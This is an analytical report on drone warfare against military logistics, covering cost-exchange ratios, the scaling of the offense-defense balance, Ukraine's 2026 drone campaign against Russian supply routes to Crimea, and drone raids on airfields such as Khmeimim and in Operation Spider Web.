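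Many supplies also have to pass through several facilities in turn. Cargo might need a port, a railway and an airfield, each open 80% of the time and closing independently of the others. If it cannot wait between them, it can get through only when all three are open, which is about 51% of the time. Warehouses between them raise that share towards 80%, because cargo that has left the port can wait for the railway to reopen.

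Drivers who quit after an attack do not come back when the road reopens, so their loss can last longer than the closure. Suppose there is one successful attack a day, each drives away 1% of the remaining drivers, and employers fill 5% of the vacancies each day. The workforce settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83% of its full size. A port with 80% availability would then move only about 67% of its normal cargo, if the number of drivers limits how much it can move. Crews can clear a road in hours, but at that rate of hiring a vacancy lasts 20 days on average, so losing a few drivers can matter as much as closures that happen far more often.

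Insurers could have a more abrupt effect. If they stop covering ships in a harbour, commercial vessels may stay away even though the port is physically open. Governments can insure ships themselves, and military ships don't need commercial cover. But, as Reed told the Senate, private ships would provide most of the capacity for supplying American forces overseas in wartime.

### Where averages mislead

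The formula assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, but real attackers often save up their weapons and use them together. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains the difference with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer who studied missile combat. Lanchester's laws describe a continuous exchange of fire, whereas in a salvo many guided weapons arrive at once, and the outcome depends on whether there are more than the defence can handle.

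For example, if a defence can stop nine drones a night and the attacker sends ten a night for a week, seven get through. If all 70 arrive on one night, 61 get through, and a single crew that needs six hours to clear up each hit would take more than two weeks. Concentrated attacks can also help the defender. If seven hits land close together and several crews can work on them at once, the port loses six hours in a week instead of six hours a day.

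Analysts simulate individual waves of attack when timing matters, because a commander who needs the runway on the first morning of a war cares more about those hours than about an average over the year. *Runway Trap*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, models successive Chinese missile attacks on Taiwan's airfields, estimates the effect of missile defences and repair crews, and counts the hours the runways would be unusable.

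The interception rate also changes as each side adapts. By early 2025, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine was countering the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, with small interceptor drones guided by radar, microphones and cameras. Russia responded by fitting a jet engine, which roughly doubled the drone's speed to 300–350 kilometres an hour but reduced its range and the size of its warhead. According to Meduza, the jet models cost several times as much as the old ones. By September 2026, Ukraine was stopping 55% of the jet drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At that rate, ten drones a day would leave the port in the example open only 47% of the time.

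This exchange is also evidence against part of the hypothesis that weapons will become slower and harder to see. When defenders learned to stop a slow drone, Russia built a faster and more expensive one. Vernon expected something like this in 2024, when he wrote that expensive cruise missiles can be the better buy once 98% of slow drones are being lost. He also thought attackers might instead pay for quieter engines and smaller heat and radar signatures.

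Finally, the formula assumes that neither side runs out of weapons. If a defender has 600 interceptors and fires one at each of ten drones a day, the stock lasts 60 days. Availability is 80% during that time, then drops to 29% because all ten drones get through. Real stocks are that small. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. On March 2, 2026, days into the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates reported that Iran had already targeted that country alone with 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles. The attacker's supply is also limited, but Russia said in 2026 that it was aiming to build up to a thousand Geran-2s a day.

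### What each side pays

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the attacker spends with what the defender spends or loses as a result. The US Army requested $12.2 billion in its 2027 budget to buy 2,798 of the newest Patriot missiles, or about $4.4 million each, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*. Horowitz and Kahn use $35,000 as the price of a Shahed-type drone, within a range of $20,000 to $50,000. A defender who fires one Patriot at one drone therefore spends about $125 for every dollar the attacker spends, or between about $90 and $220 across that price range.

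Cheaper interceptors can reverse this ratio. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes interceptors that cost about a thirty-fifth as much as the drone in this example, so a defender could miss many times and still spend less. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping one of Russia's jet drones at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. A cost-exchange ratio therefore applies to a particular pair of weapons, not to drone warfare in general.

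Counting only the price of shots also leaves out half of the definition. In the port example, the attacker spends $350,000 a day on ten drones, and a defender who fires one $1,000 interceptor at each spends $10,000. One drone still gets through, and if the six-hour closure costs the defender more than $340,000, the defender's total cost exceeds the attacker's. But an attacker who loses nine drones out of ten spends $350,000 for each hit, which is why CSIS warns that Shaheds could be cheap without being cost-effective.

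An interceptor can be worth firing even when it costs far more than the drone. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by a US Army air defence officer, argues that its cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. A shot is worth firing when its price is less than the cost of a hit multiplied by the chance that the shot prevents it. For a $2.5 billion destroyer, a $4.4 million missile is worth firing even if it has only one chance in 500 of saving the ship. For the port, even if the drone would certainly have hit and the missile would certainly stop it, the shot is worth firing only if each hour of closure costs more than about $730,000. That may be true while an armoured brigade is unloading, but it is unlikely on an ordinary day.

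CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* makes a similar case about the Red Sea, where the US Navy fired missiles costing about $2 million at Houthi drones reported to cost $2,000. Cheaper interceptors have shorter ranges, so a ship carrying only those could protect itself but not nearby merchant vessels. When the destroyer USS Gravely used its close-range gun on an incoming missile, the shots were cheap but the missile came within a mile of the ship. CSIS nevertheless concedes that the United States cannot afford to keep intercepting every attack for years, and that air defences only give it time to end the threat in some other way.

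Attrition is designed to use up that time. In a single raid, the defender can reasonably ignore the price of a shot, but over hundreds of nights the spending adds up and the stock of interceptors shrinks. *Iran's targeting of our THAAD TPY-2 radars is a big freaking deal* (Breaking Defense, 2026), about Iran's attacks on the radars of an American missile defence system, includes the argument that success matters more than cost per round. It also includes a warning that cost remains a problem even when the defended asset is valuable, because budgets have limits.

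An older test in American missile defence policy rejected a defence if its interceptors cost more than the missiles they were meant to stop. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects that the test assumes an opponent who knows the true cost ratio and is confident of it. The objection also applies to some extent to drone campaigns, because an attacker can count the drones it sent but can rarely see what the defender fired at them or what a closure cost.

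### Do larger numbers favour attack or defence?

Both sides are buying more machines every year. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Many earlier definitions of the offense-defense balance assumed a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attacking forces could just beat $1 million of defences, $6 million could just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change with the size of the contest.

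Their model of a ground invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose and spreads its forces evenly. The attacker packs its forces into a few points, up to the most that can usefully fit, and loses two units for every defending unit it meets. With ten points, room for one unit of force at each and equal forces on both sides, the amount that breaks through is:

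| Size of each side's force | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

At first, extra forces help the attacker, who can exploit gaps because the defender is thin everywhere. Later, the defender has enough forces at every point to stop a fully concentrated attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they call the later stage defensive saturation. Saturation requires that the defender can hold any point it covers fully and can afford to cover every point.

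Some researchers doubt that missile defence can reach saturation. Their model gives each interceptor a fixed chance of hitting its target, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. The availability formula with a constant interception rate makes the same assumption. If ten drones a day meet ten interceptors and 90% of the interceptors hit, one drone gets through and the port is open 80% of the time. With a hundred of each, ten drones get through a day and availability falls to 29%, although the interception rate and the ratio between the sides are unchanged.

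Defending drones might do better than missiles because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it plausible, but far from certain, that greater numbers would eventually favour the defender against swarms. The model covers only one round of fighting, while a campaign of attrition has many. They expect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not tested this in depth.

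Later simulations also find thresholds. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates defenders protecting a single valuable asset and finds that the asset's chance of destruction drops sharply once the number of defenders passes a critical level. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds a critical weapon range, below which the attacking swarm is effectively 10 to 100 times larger. Both results depend on the simulated scenario, so they are better evidence that a threshold exists than for any particular value. They suggest that a half-built defence may be much less than half as effective as a complete one.

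There is a strong case that defending a fixed site costs less than attacking it. A gun or an interceptor at a harbour does not have to travel hundreds of kilometres to be used. Vernon notes that short range and small payloads, the main weaknesses of cheap drones, matter much less over friendly territory. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, criticises much of the literature for its untested assumption that new technologies make attack easier than defence.

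A defender can sometimes afford to protect every site, even though the attacker chooses where to concentrate. Suppose a defender has 200 interceptors spread evenly across 20 sites. An attacker who sends 50 drones to one site meets only ten interceptors, because the other 190 are at other sites. To be ready for 50 drones at every site, the defender needs 1,000 interceptors, which cost $1 million at $1,000 each. The 50 drones cost $1.75 million at $35,000 each. In this example, the defender can cover every site for less than the attack costs, and still has 950 interceptors afterwards.

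The defender's cost advantage depends on the number of sites. If one interceptor always stops one drone, covering every site is cheaper than the raid as long as there are fewer than 35 sites, because a drone costs 35 times as much as an interceptor. If each drone takes three interceptors, the limit falls to about 12. The cost of crews, radars and launchers lowers it further. A country with a handful of vital ports and airfields could stay under that limit. A road would be harder to cover, because if each defended post protected five kilometres, 300 kilometres of highway would need 60 posts.

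## What have drones done to military supply roads?

Since early 2026 Ukraine has sent mid-range drones against the roads, bridges and railways that supply Russian forces in the occupied south of the country. No other attempt to wear down an army's supply with cheap drones has left so much evidence, including video, satellite images, official decrees and petrol queues. Much of it comes from the two armies, which have opposite reasons to distort it. By December the campaign had made Russian supply slower and more expensive but had not stopped it.

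### The road to Crimea

Russia seized Crimea, a peninsula on the Black Sea, in 2014, and in 2022 it occupied the coast that joins the peninsula to Russia by land. Supplies can reach Crimea from Russia by bridge or ferry across the Kerch Strait, or by land along the coast. After an attack damaged the bridge in October 2022, Russia kept heavy lorries and fuel tankers off it, and the land route became more important. The main road on that route is the R-280, which runs for about 700 kilometres from Rostov-on-Don in Russia through the occupied cities of Mariupol and Melitopol. It supplies Russian troops in Crimea and on the southern front.

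Shallow lagoons separate much of Crimea from the mainland, so all road traffic between them has to use a few crossings near Chonhar, Henichesk and Armiansk. If the highway is blocked near Mariupol, drivers can take other roads, but they have very few alternatives at the edge of Crimea.

### From radars to lorries to bridges

The fullest dataset on the campaign's first six months comes from *Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network* (2026) by ACLED, a non-profit that records armed conflict around the world event by event. ACLED divides the six months into three phases.

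In January and February, Ukraine carried out 20 to 25 attacks a month in the area around the road, mainly on radars, air defence systems and depots in Crimea. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, reports that Ukraine stepped up its strikes on air defences in late 2025. ISW counted at least 107 strikes on Russian air defences and radars between November and late May, and could locate 89 of them. Cheap drones are easy to shoot down if radar detects them in time, so Ukraine needed gaps in Russia's air defences before it could use them against lorries.

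In March and April the number of attacks rose from 46 to 80 a month, and those on lorries, fuel tankers and convoys rose from 11 to 30. Tochnyi, a group of analysts who work from public footage, counted 28 strikes on locomotives and freight trains from March to May, according to The Insider's *Roads of death*. Russia moves most of its heavy equipment and fuel by rail, and its state railway company was already short of locomotives. After drones struck a locomotive on June 8, the authorities in Crimea stopped running passenger trains at night.

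Attacks dropped in mid-May, after Russia had closed the R-280 to military traffic, begun to escort convoys and restricted when military vehicles could move. On May 27 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced "Logistics Lockdown", which gave units $113 million to buy more mid-range drones. Attacks rose from 25 a week in late May to 42 a week in early June, when Ukraine also began to strike the crossings themselves. It hit the road bridge at Chonhar on June 8 and attacked Henichesk on three days that month. Russia laid pontoon bridges beside the damaged bridges, and Ukraine attacked some of the pontoon bridges within days.

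ACLED's main conclusion is that Ukraine changed its targets as Russia adapted. When convoys moved to secondary roads, the drones struck those roads and their bridges. When Russia sent more by rail and sea, attacks on trains and ships increased. ACLED counted at least 200 ships that Ukraine attacked in the waters around Crimea in July, though some were tankers carrying oil to foreign buyers rather than supplying Crimea.

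### The drones

The best-known drone of the campaign is the Hornet, made by a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It weighs about 15 kilograms with a warhead of up to 5 kilograms, which is enough to destroy a lorry. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* gives its price as $5,000. The basic version flies about 50 kilometres, but Ukrainian units extended its range to between 150 and 250 kilometres by adding Starlink satellite terminals and making other changes.

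Bridges need bigger charges, consistent with the cube-root law, under which many small charges do poorly against thick concrete. The Behemoth, a Ukrainian drone, carries a warhead of about 70 kilograms up to 300 kilometres. But an attacker can reduce traffic over a bridge without bringing it down. At Armiansk, four holes in the deck led Russia to build an embankment beside the bridge and send vehicles over that instead. Elsewhere, many smaller holes left bridges standing but unable to carry heavy loads.

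ACLED puts the cost of each drone, including those used against bridges, at less than $50,000, compared with about $2 million for a Storm Shadow cruise missile. Ukraine struck the Chonhar crossing with cruise missiles in 2023 but could not afford to keep doing so. With drones, it could attack 40 times for the price of one missile, so it could strike again whenever Russia finished a repair. ACLED also cites reports that 5,000 to 8,000 people in about ten drone units were attacking the supplies of 250,000 to 300,000 Russian soldiers.

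The drones are only partly autonomous. A pilot looks for vehicles through the satellite link, and software recognises the target and holds the aim during the last part of the flight. The Hornet could technically carry out the whole attack without a person, but its developer says that the operator makes the final decision to strike. *Logistic Lockdown* (Massacesi and Infante, 2026), from the Italian think tank CeSI, also describes a human operator who approves each attack. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (Wong Yee Fay, 2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that such software guidance removes the need for a link and makes the drone immune to jamming. That can be true of the final approach, but losing the link still hampers a crew that uses it to search a road.

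The Hornet supports the forecast that future weapons will be smaller, since it weighs far less than a Shahed and can still reach 150 kilometres or more behind the front. It offers little support for the forecast that they will also be slower, because it searches the road from the air and attacks within hours of launch.

### Counting the strikes

ACLED's analysts drew a 20-kilometre zone around the R-280 and a 10-kilometre zone around the road crossings into Crimea. They took all the battles, explosions and other remote attacks that ACLED had recorded there between January 1 and June 30, 2026, and sorted them by target using the short note attached to each event. They found 361 Ukrainian attacks, nine in ten of them by drones.

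An event in such a dataset is a report of violence in one place on one day. It may represent one drone or twenty, so 361 attacks could mean many more than 361 hits. The zone includes radars and depots that have little to do with road traffic, and it leaves out the supply roads further north. The dataset also omits unreported attacks and most drones that Russia shot down before they reached a target. Most importantly, it does not measure how much cargo arrived. ACLED's title describes Ukraine as "dismantling" the supply network, which is a stronger claim than a count of attacks can support.

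Other counts differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Who counted | Period | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISW | May | at least 35 lorries and other vehicles | footage located on a map, near highways in the south |
| Tochnyi | May | 130 strikes on supply vehicles | footage located on a map |
| Ukraine's K-2 drone brigade | May | 344 vehicles | the brigade's own report |
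| Clément Molin, a French analyst | May 1 to about June 20 | more than 500 strikes on vehicles | video, not all of it located |
| ACLED | January to June | 361 attacks on all kinds of target | coded reports, R-280 zone only |

For May alone, one brigade claimed more than twice as many vehicles as Tochnyi located for all Ukrainian units together. Both could be reporting honestly. A brigade sees the video from all of its drones, while outside analysts see only published clips, and the brigade's total may include cars and light vehicles near the front. Analysts could map about 270 of Molin's 500 strikes, according to ISW figures that Charter97 (2026) relayed. But Meduza (2026) pointed out in May that both Moscow and Kyiv hide their losses and exaggerate the effect of their strikes.

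The total number of located strikes is unreliable, so in June Meduza, a Russian news outlet that publishes from abroad, measured their distance from the front instead. The typical distance increased clearly in May and June 2026 after years of little change. This measure is reliable if the chance of locating a strike does not depend on its distance from the front, as Meduza's analysts assumed. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a unit may be more eager to publish a hit 150 kilometres behind the front than one five kilometres behind it.

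The largest reported increase comes from Ukraine's drone forces, which told CNN that the number of mid-range missions had grown 28-fold in a year (Lister, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues, *No fuel, no weapons*). No outside count confirms that figure, which covers missions rather than hits. But independent counts also rose, with Tochnyi's monthly total going from 55 in April to 130 in May and ACLED's more than tripling between January and April.

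### Fewer lorries on the road

The only traffic figures come from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces. The Insider quotes him as saying that 11,000 vehicles a day, including 3,800 lorries, used the R-280 before the campaign. By early June, he said, this had fallen to 6,500 vehicles, including 1,100 lorries, a 71% drop in lorries. CNN quotes him as saying that freight at the Chonhar bridge also fell by 71%, in two weeks in June. Because the percentages are identical, the two reports may describe a single claim and should not count as separate evidence.

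Even if the numbers are right, destroyed lorries cannot explain most of the drop. Molin's figure of 500 strikes over seven weeks comes to about ten a day across all the occupied areas. If every strike had been on the R-280, drones would have hit fewer than 1% of the 1,100 lorries still using it each day. The true number of hits was probably higher, but even three times as many would be under 3%.

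Bans and fear probably reduced lorry traffic more than the strikes themselves did. The Russian-appointed governor of Kherson region restricted lorry traffic on the highway on May 21, and some of the missing lorries must have moved to other roads. Drivers and their employers also have to consider the risk over many trips. A driver who ran a risk of one in 110 every day for a month would have about a 24% chance of being hit. Emily Ferris reports in *Ukraine's Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia's Rear Defences*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, that private carriers were struggling to insure vehicles for the route. If insurers priced the risk this way, a premium for a month's work would have cost a good part of the lorry's value.

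Russia sent freight in long convoys on secondary roads, with soldiers to guard them. Some units moved at night, carried fuel in civilian vehicles, or painted lorries with black and white stripes to confuse the drones' software. The Insider cites a Telegram channel's estimate that the detours were 1.7 to 2.1 times as long as the normal routes, and that Ukraine found each new route within three to five days. If a lorry spends most of its working time driving, such a detour cuts its weekly deliveries to between 48% and 59% of normal, even if no drone finds it.

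The pontoon bridges caused further delay because, as Ferris notes, they cannot bear heavy axle loads and vehicles cross them much more slowly than a proper bridge. The resulting queues were easy targets. A Ukrainian regiment said it struck a group of about 50 lorries near Armiansk on June 10, after damage to other crossings had sent traffic that way. Each closed crossing made the remaining ones slower and more dangerous, much as one damaged network slows the repair of another in the model.

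### Mines and drones that wait

Ukraine has also used drones to drop mines on the road. According to The Insider, the mines explode when they sense movement, and on May 29 the occupation authorities closed a section of the R-280 for nearly a day because of them. The day before, burning fuel tankers had blocked the highway only briefly, the Kyiv Independent reports.

A burnt-out lorry blocks a road until somebody drags it aside, and drivers can see when it is gone. Nobody can confirm from a distance that a road is free of mines, so a crew has to check it slowly and in the open, where drones can attack them too. In the formula for availability, drones raise the number of successful attacks and mines raise the clearance time. If a road closed for one full day after every seven days open, its availability would fall to about 88%. A false report of mines could reduce availability almost as much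 as a real one.

A Russian military channel on Telegram commented that widespread mining was far more likely to stop traffic than strikes on individual vehicles. So far that has not happened on the R-280. The longest disruptions later in the year came from damaged bridges, and mines seem to have contributed less.

Drones that land and wait are closer to the weapon that the forecasters described. Near the front, both armies have landed small drones beside roads, where they sit with their motors off until a vehicle passes. They can watch a road this way for much longer than they could in flight. Drivers get no warning from motor noise, and escorts have to search the verges as well as the sky. These drones have a short range, so they mainly affect the last 20 kilometres or so of a supply route. In July, RSIS still treated lying in ambush as something that the mid-range drones used against roads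 further back might be able to do later.

### The earlier case of roadside bombs

Armies had faced cheap weapons lying in wait on their supply roads before. In Iraq after 2003, and later in Afghanistan, insurgents hid home-made bombs beside or under the roads that American and allied convoys used. These bombs killed more American soldiers in the two wars than any other weapon. The United States responded with jammers and patrols that searched the roads, and it spent more than $40 billion on over 20,000 heavily armoured vehicles. It also moved some cargo from lorries to aircraft. Supplies kept arriving throughout both wars, but keeping them moving cost vastly more than the bombs did.

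Russia's position in the south is in some ways harder than the Americans' was. An insurgent had to go to the road to plant a bomb, and patrols could sometimes catch him there, but the crew of a mid-range drone may be more than 100 kilometres away. Armour that protects a vehicle's floor from a buried bomb does much less against a drone that dives from above. The Americans could also fly over the bombs because nobody contested the sky. The Russian army has one advantage that the Americans lacked. The same road leads back to its home territory, so it can send replacement lorries, fuel and engineers without shipping them across an ocean.

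### Fuel, food and the front line

The clearest effects so far have been on civilians in Crimea. In early June most filling stations there limited customers to 20 litres, and later in the month they reportedly stopped selling petrol to civilians. Shops restricted sales of sugar, flour and cooking oil, and officials blamed panic buying. A minister in the Russian-run government of Crimea acknowledged that officials had to arrange fuel for companies delivering food and medicine after the attacks on the highway. His admission is stronger evidence than Ukrainian claims because he had reason to play the problem down.

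Ukraine's highway attacks and its longer-range drone strikes on Russian oil refineries both contributed to the fuel shortage. By November, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), oil and gas sites accounted for nearly half of Ukraine's recorded deep strikes, which affected around 60% of Russia's refining capacity. In June, fuel restrictions also appeared in the Russian regions of Belgorod and Kursk, hundreds of kilometres from the R-280. Some of the queues in Crimea would probably have formed even without the highway attacks.

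How much the shortages affected the army is much harder to tell. Dmytro Putiata, a former Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that earlier mid-range strikes had already forced some Russian units to cut their diesel use by up to 20% and move depots further back, in some cases into Russia. Fuel also runs the generators that charge drone batteries, so a shortage can reduce the number of drones in the air. ISW relayed a partisan group's report that Russia was withdrawing a regiment from a remote spit of land because strikes had disrupted its supplies. A Ukrainian army spokesman confirmed the disruption but not the withdrawal.

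Most of the slowdown in Russia's advance came before attacks on lorries could have had much effect, although several writers link it to the campaign. ISW calculated that Russian forces took an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.8 in the same months of 2025, but attacks on lorries became frequent only in April and May. ISW gives several reasons for Ukraine's improvement, including better planning, more drones at the front and Russia's loss of Starlink. Russian casualties had also reportedly exceeded recruitment since December 2025. RSIS says that in May Russia suffered its first monthly net loss of territory in years, but ISW had already reported such a loss for April.

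Two analysts whom The Insider interviewed in June disagreed about the campaign's military value. One, from the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the Russian army, argued that cutting off Crimea served mainly political ends because the heaviest fighting was further north, where supplies came through Donetsk and Horlivka. Attacks on those northern roads, the analyst said, would have to increase severalfold to change the fighting. The other, Kirill Mikhailov, replied that the Crimean route also supplied Russian troops near Orikhiv, on the southern front, where Ukraine was counterattacking. The two positions are compatible, since the Crimean route could matter a good deal in the south and little further north.

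An earlier Russian campaign suggests that such attacks can help an army take a city, given enough time. From early 2025 a Russian drone unit called Rubikon attacked the roads behind Ukrainian positions, and ISW credits this with helping Russia take Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. Infantry still had to take the ground, slowly and with heavy losses. The drone attacks also became less effective once Ukraine began killing Rubikon's pilots in large numbers in August 2025. Any campaign that depends on partly autonomous drones is vulnerable to the loss of its pilots, including Ukraine's.

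### From the summer to December

Molin predicted in June that Russian front-line units would run short of food and ammunition by the end of the summer if the strikes continued at the same rate. The strikes increased. Axe (2026) reports in *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* that 630 Russian lorries were hit in August and 770 in September, the most of any month of the year, even though the lorries now travelled in convoys with their own air defences. Brovdi said that Russia had lost 75% of its ferry capacity across the Kerch Strait by mid-July, but the general shortage that Molin predicted did not clearly appear.

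In November, John Helin, founder of the Finnish analysis group Black Bird, described the limits of Ukraine's strikes in The Insider's *Ukraine is targeting the main and backup supply routes to Crimea* (2026). Ukraine had struck at least six bridges near Rostov and Novoazovsk since early October, and each closure pushed lorries onto smaller roads. But Russia could repair small bridges and build temporary crossings, and Ukraine then had to strike again. Helin thought that Ukraine had disrupted routes for days or weeks but had not kept them shut for months despite repairs, and that Russia was not close to losing its connections to Crimea.

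On November 16 and 17 Ukraine struck the Kerch Bridge, and the arch that carried its road over the shipping channel collapsed. Reuters' *Russia says Ukraine struck bridge to Crimea for second day* (2026) describes the second strike as part of the biggest Ukrainian drone attack of the war, according to Russian defence ministry data. *The Kerch Bridge lost its road arch* (2026), from the small analysis site Vigil Consilium, notes that heavy freight had left the road deck years earlier, so Russia lost a passenger route and a reserve. The railway beside the road matters more. Trains crossed again on November 17, and Russia's transport ministry announced a suspension two days later. By December 1 passenger trains were crossing at 25 to 30 kilometres an hour instead of up to 120, according to Rushton's *Ukraine tightens the noose around occupied Crimea* (2026).

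Vigil Consilium listed three signs that would indicate a lasting effect on Crimea: a restricted railway, a land road that stays cut, or rationing. None was documented on November 18. Two weeks later the railway was running under a speed restriction, which partly meets the first test, though slow trains can still carry a great deal. The land road was still open, but fuel was scarce again. A Ukrainian researcher quoted in NV's *Crimea faces fuel crisis after Crimean Bridge strikes* explained that fuel lorries had not been using the road span when it fell, but the traffic that had used it was now competing with them for space on the ferries.

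Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the industrial region in the east, had run out of strength. In the last week of November Russia lost territory on net for the sixth week in a row, but the loss was the smallest of the six, and Ukraine gained no ground. Much of the supply for the Donbas comes through Donetsk and Horlivka, where Ukrainian drones also attacked the roads, so the campaign on the coastal highway can account for only part of the slowdown.

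## What have drones done to airfields?

An army can replace a burnt-out lorry in days, but some military aircraft take years to build and others are no longer in production. Attackers on airfields have therefore usually targeted parked aircraft rather than runways. Drones have made such attacks easier, and at some bases defenders have moved their aircraft elsewhere because of the threat.

### Attacks before drones

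Vick (1995), in *Snakes in the Eagle's Nest*, a history for RAND, counted at least 645 ground attacks on air bases in ten conflicts between 1940 and 1992. Soldiers, commandos and guerrillas destroyed or damaged over 2,000 aircraft in them, about three per attack. Vick sorted the attacks by their main aim:

| Main aim | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy aircraft and equipment | 384 | 60% |
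| Harass the defenders | 173 | 27% |
| Stop the defender using the airfield | 47 | 7% |
| Capture the airfield | 41 | 6% |

Capturing an airfield or putting it out of use typically took a regiment, usually a few thousand soldiers. Destroying aircraft took far fewer. In North Africa during the Second World War, the SAS, a British special forces unit, did it with teams of three to five men. Small drones can do the work of such a team, but that does not mean they can capture an airfield or put it out of use.

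In three-quarters of the attacks, the attackers used standoff weapons, such as mortars and rockets, fired from outside the fence. In Vietnam the share was 96%, because minefields, fences and lights made it hard to get inside American bases. Mortars and rockets could reach the aircraft from up to about 10 kilometres beyond the fence. The Americans never controlled this ground, and the army commanders who could have patrolled it gave other missions priority. The bases remained vulnerable until the end of the war.

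Drones greatly enlarge the area from which an airfield can be attacked. A weapon with a range of 10 kilometres can be launched from anywhere in an area of about 310 square kilometres, if the base is treated as a single point. For an FPV drone on a 20-kilometre optical fibre, the area is about 1,260 square kilometres, and for a drone that flies 800 kilometres, it is about 2 million. Patrols can search the first area and perhaps part of the second. The defender has to rely on stopping the longest-range drones in flight.

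Vick found that the SAS raids made a major contribution in North Africa because the two air forces were so evenly matched that each lost aircraft mattered. In the other older attacks, defenders lost aircraft, equipment and people and had to keep troops on guard duty, but the raids did not have much influence on the wars.

### Khmeimim: a long campaign with few drones

Khmeimim, Russia's main air base in Syria, came under attack on the evening of December 31, 2017. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing two unnamed sources, reported that mortar fire had destroyed seven aircraft and an ammunition depot. The Russian state news agency TASS (2018) carried a denial from the defence ministry, which said that mortar fire had killed two servicemen, but that the report of seven lost aircraft was fake and the air group was still carrying out all its missions.

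Photographs that a Russian reporter published the same day contradicted part of the denial. One showed a Su-24 bomber with a leaking fuel tank, and another showed a Su-24 with a torn tail, possibly the same aircraft. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, matched the buildings in the background to the base and concluded that the attack had done more damage than the ministry wanted the public to know. The photographs are good evidence that at least one aircraft was damaged, but they do not confirm that seven were destroyed. It is also uncertain whether the attackers used mortars, because an unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that the weapons were home-made drones.

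Five days later, 13 drones attacked Khmeimim and Russia's naval base at Tartus. Russia said it jammed six, shot down seven and suffered no damage. Russian officers argued that the attackers must have had help from a technically advanced country, but a second article in DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* series pointed out that all the parts were sold online.

The attacks went on for at least another 20 months. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted 23 drone attacks between January and late August 2018, 13 of them in July, according to France 24's *Rise in drone attacks on Russian airbase in Syria*. In September 2019 the Russian ministry said it had destroyed 118 drones in two years, according to UAS Vision, a trade news site. Dawn's *Russian military claims downing of 58 drones operated by militants in Syria* (2019) adds that 27 rockets had also been aimed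 at the base that year. The ministry had reason to exaggerate its success, as its account of the New Year's Eve attack shows, but the Observatory agreed that the defences had brought down every drone in the 2018 attacks.

The campaign was sustained but very small, averaging one drone every six days. Even if each of the 23 attacks in 2018 had stopped flying for two hours, the base would have been closed for less than 1% of the year. Sending so few drones allowed the attackers to keep going for two years, but it also meant they could not wear the base down.

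### Operation Spider Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small FPV drones from lorries parked near four Russian air bases, two in central Russia, one in the Arctic and one in Siberia. Ukraine's president put the number of drones at 117, according to CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*. A lorry bound for a fifth base, Ukrainka, near the Chinese border, caught fire and exploded on the way. The SBU had spent about a year and a half preparing. The drones cost less than $1,000 each, so 117 of them would have cost less than $117,000, not counting the lorries, agents and planning.

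Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) collected analysts' counts from public video and satellite images. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gave the American estimate, and Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a senior NATO official's. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) compared official statements with the imagery.

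| Who counted | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | no separate figure |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| DeepState, Ukrainian analysts | 25 | no separate figure |
| CyberBoroshno, Ukrainian analysts | 22 or 23 | no separate figure |
| US officials | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Emil Kastehelmi, Black Bird Group | up to 19 | 11 |
| Liang | no separate figure | 12 |

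The estimates of aircraft destroyed agree closely. Justin Bronk of RUSI also reached 12, all of them bombers, in Reuters' *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025). Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a "hit", which can include a bomber that burned out, one with a hole in its wing and one that was already unable to fly. Kastehelmi thought some of the damaged Tu-22M3 bombers were already unable to fly. DeepState found attacks on only 25 aircraft in the video the SBU released, so the claim of 41 depends on 16 hits that the public has not seen.

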